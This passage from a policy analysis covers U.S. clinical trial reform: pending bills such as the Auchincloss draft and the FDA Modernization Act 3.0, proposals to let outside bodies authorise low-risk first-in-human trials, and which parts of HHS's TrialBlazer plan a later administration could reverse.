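| Next-Generation U.S. Clinical Development to Accelerate Cures | Outside bodies oversee low-risk first trials; hospitals run trials as part of ordinary care | Auchincloss (Democrat), Morgan Griffith (Republican) | Draft, with reintroduction planned for early 2027 |
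| Clinical Trial Modernization Act | Lowers the financial barriers for participants | Senators Tim Scott (Republican), Mark Warner (Democrat) | Sent to the Senate Finance Committee after its introduction in April |
| Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act | Wider access to some experimental treatments made for one patient | Representatives Diana Harshbarger, Andy Biggs (both Republican) | Introduced in June |
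| FDA Modernization Act 3.0 | Removes references to animal tests from FDA's IND rules | Senators of both parties | Passed the Senate in December 2025; waiting for the House |

Any bill that has not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Losing the FDA Modernization Act 3.0 would matter least, because FDA's September rule on "nonclinical" testing already does most of what the bill would require. The other bills have the best chance of passing if they are attached to the fee renewal, which Congress can hardly let fail.

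Auchincloss plans to introduce a first version of his bill in the autumn, reintroduce it early in 2027 and try to attach it to the fee law, according to BioCentury's *Auchincloss bill would embed trials in routine care, speed FIH starts* (2026). The advocacy group 1Day Sooner is collecting signatures for its *Open Letter in Support of the Next-Generation U.S. Clinical Development*, which describes the proposal as already introduced but gives no bill number.

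### Moving the decision outside FDA

FDA's budget proposal and the Auchincloss draft both go further than the IND pilot, in which outside experts only advise. Under the draft, FDA would certify outside organisations in advance and test whether they could decide when a low-risk first trial may begin. The law firm McGuireWoods says FDA's budget proposal would apply where existing laboratory and animal data might be enough for a first trial in people.

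The House committee's report suggests giving this work to the ethics boards of university hospitals, with help from FDA or another body. Those boards now rely on FDA's toxicologists to check the animal data closely, so they would need their own. HHS might also have to change the Common Rule to let them make that kind of judgement. The change would reduce FDA's workload after its staff losses, but the agency would still have to certify and inspect the boards, and would probably have to step in when a trial went wrong.

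Committee reports do not have the force of law, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), but agencies seldom ignore the committees that set their budgets. Senator Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate health committee, proposed a similar Australian-style pilot in February. He will lose the chair when Democrats take over in January. But Auchincloss, a Democrat, is working with a senior Republican, so the idea does not depend on one party.

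Auchincloss doesn't expect the United States to match China's prices and argues for speed, saying "we cannot be three times slower". Makary's figures show a smaller gap. He put the time from a pre-IND request to permission for a trial at about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China, a ratio of about 1.7. China has said it plans to cut its time much further, so the gap may grow.

The draft would also require companies to collect clinical data in the United States, with exceptions that the health secretary would review. The House committee has endorsed a much harsher proposal to bar clinical data from China, which Auchincloss opposes. A ban would move some trials to the United States because FDA could no longer use Chinese results. It would also force companies to repeat trials, exposing more volunteers to a drug to answer questions that earlier trials had already answered.

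BIO added its own seven-part plan in November, which includes a White House office to coordinate biotechnology policy (Wu (2026), in *BIO unveils plan for US to remain biotech’s ‘global leader’*). Such an office might help keep TrialBlazer coordinated when FDA's leaders change, but it would not give the agency more reviewers.

### What a later administration could undo

Because HHS can carry out most of TrialBlazer without Congress, it was able to move quickly, and the next administration could reverse much of the plan just as quickly.

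| Measure | What it still needs | How a later government could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of manufacturing data, web page, contact centre | Nothing | FDA changes or closes them |
| Draft guidances | Final versions from FDA | FDA withdraws or rewrites them |
| IND pilot | Staff time | FDA ends it |
| Single ethics board, safe harbor for payments, link from health records to the trial registry | Formal rules | A new rule, after public comment |
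| ARPA-H and NIH research programmes | Money from Congress each year | Cancelled awards or smaller budgets |
| Fee discount, Phase 1 route that replaces the IND | Acts of Congress | Another act |

FDA cannot replace the IND through guidance, because the law requires the filing and the thirty-day wait. It can run the current pilot without Congress because the pilot keeps both requirements. An earlier Makary programme that gave selected drugs faster reviews faced questions about whether FDA could create it without Congress (AgencyIQ's *More FDA leaders are departing*). The pilot could face the same questions if FDA started treating a QRI's approval as a substitute for its own review.

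Formal rules last longer because an agency that wants to repeal one has to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. But Congress can cancel a recent rule by a simple majority in both houses if the president agrees, and a new Congress can do this to rules issued in roughly the last six months of the previous administration. HHS would therefore be wise to finish the rules on ethics boards and payments by the spring of 2028.

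A company with one drug can ignore most of this, because if it files a short IND in 2027 and FDA accepts it, the first trial will probably end before a new president takes office in January 2029. A hospital that hires staff for trials, or a university that sets up a team to advise on INDs, needs several years of business to recover the cost, so these institutions have the most reason to wait for a law before they invest.
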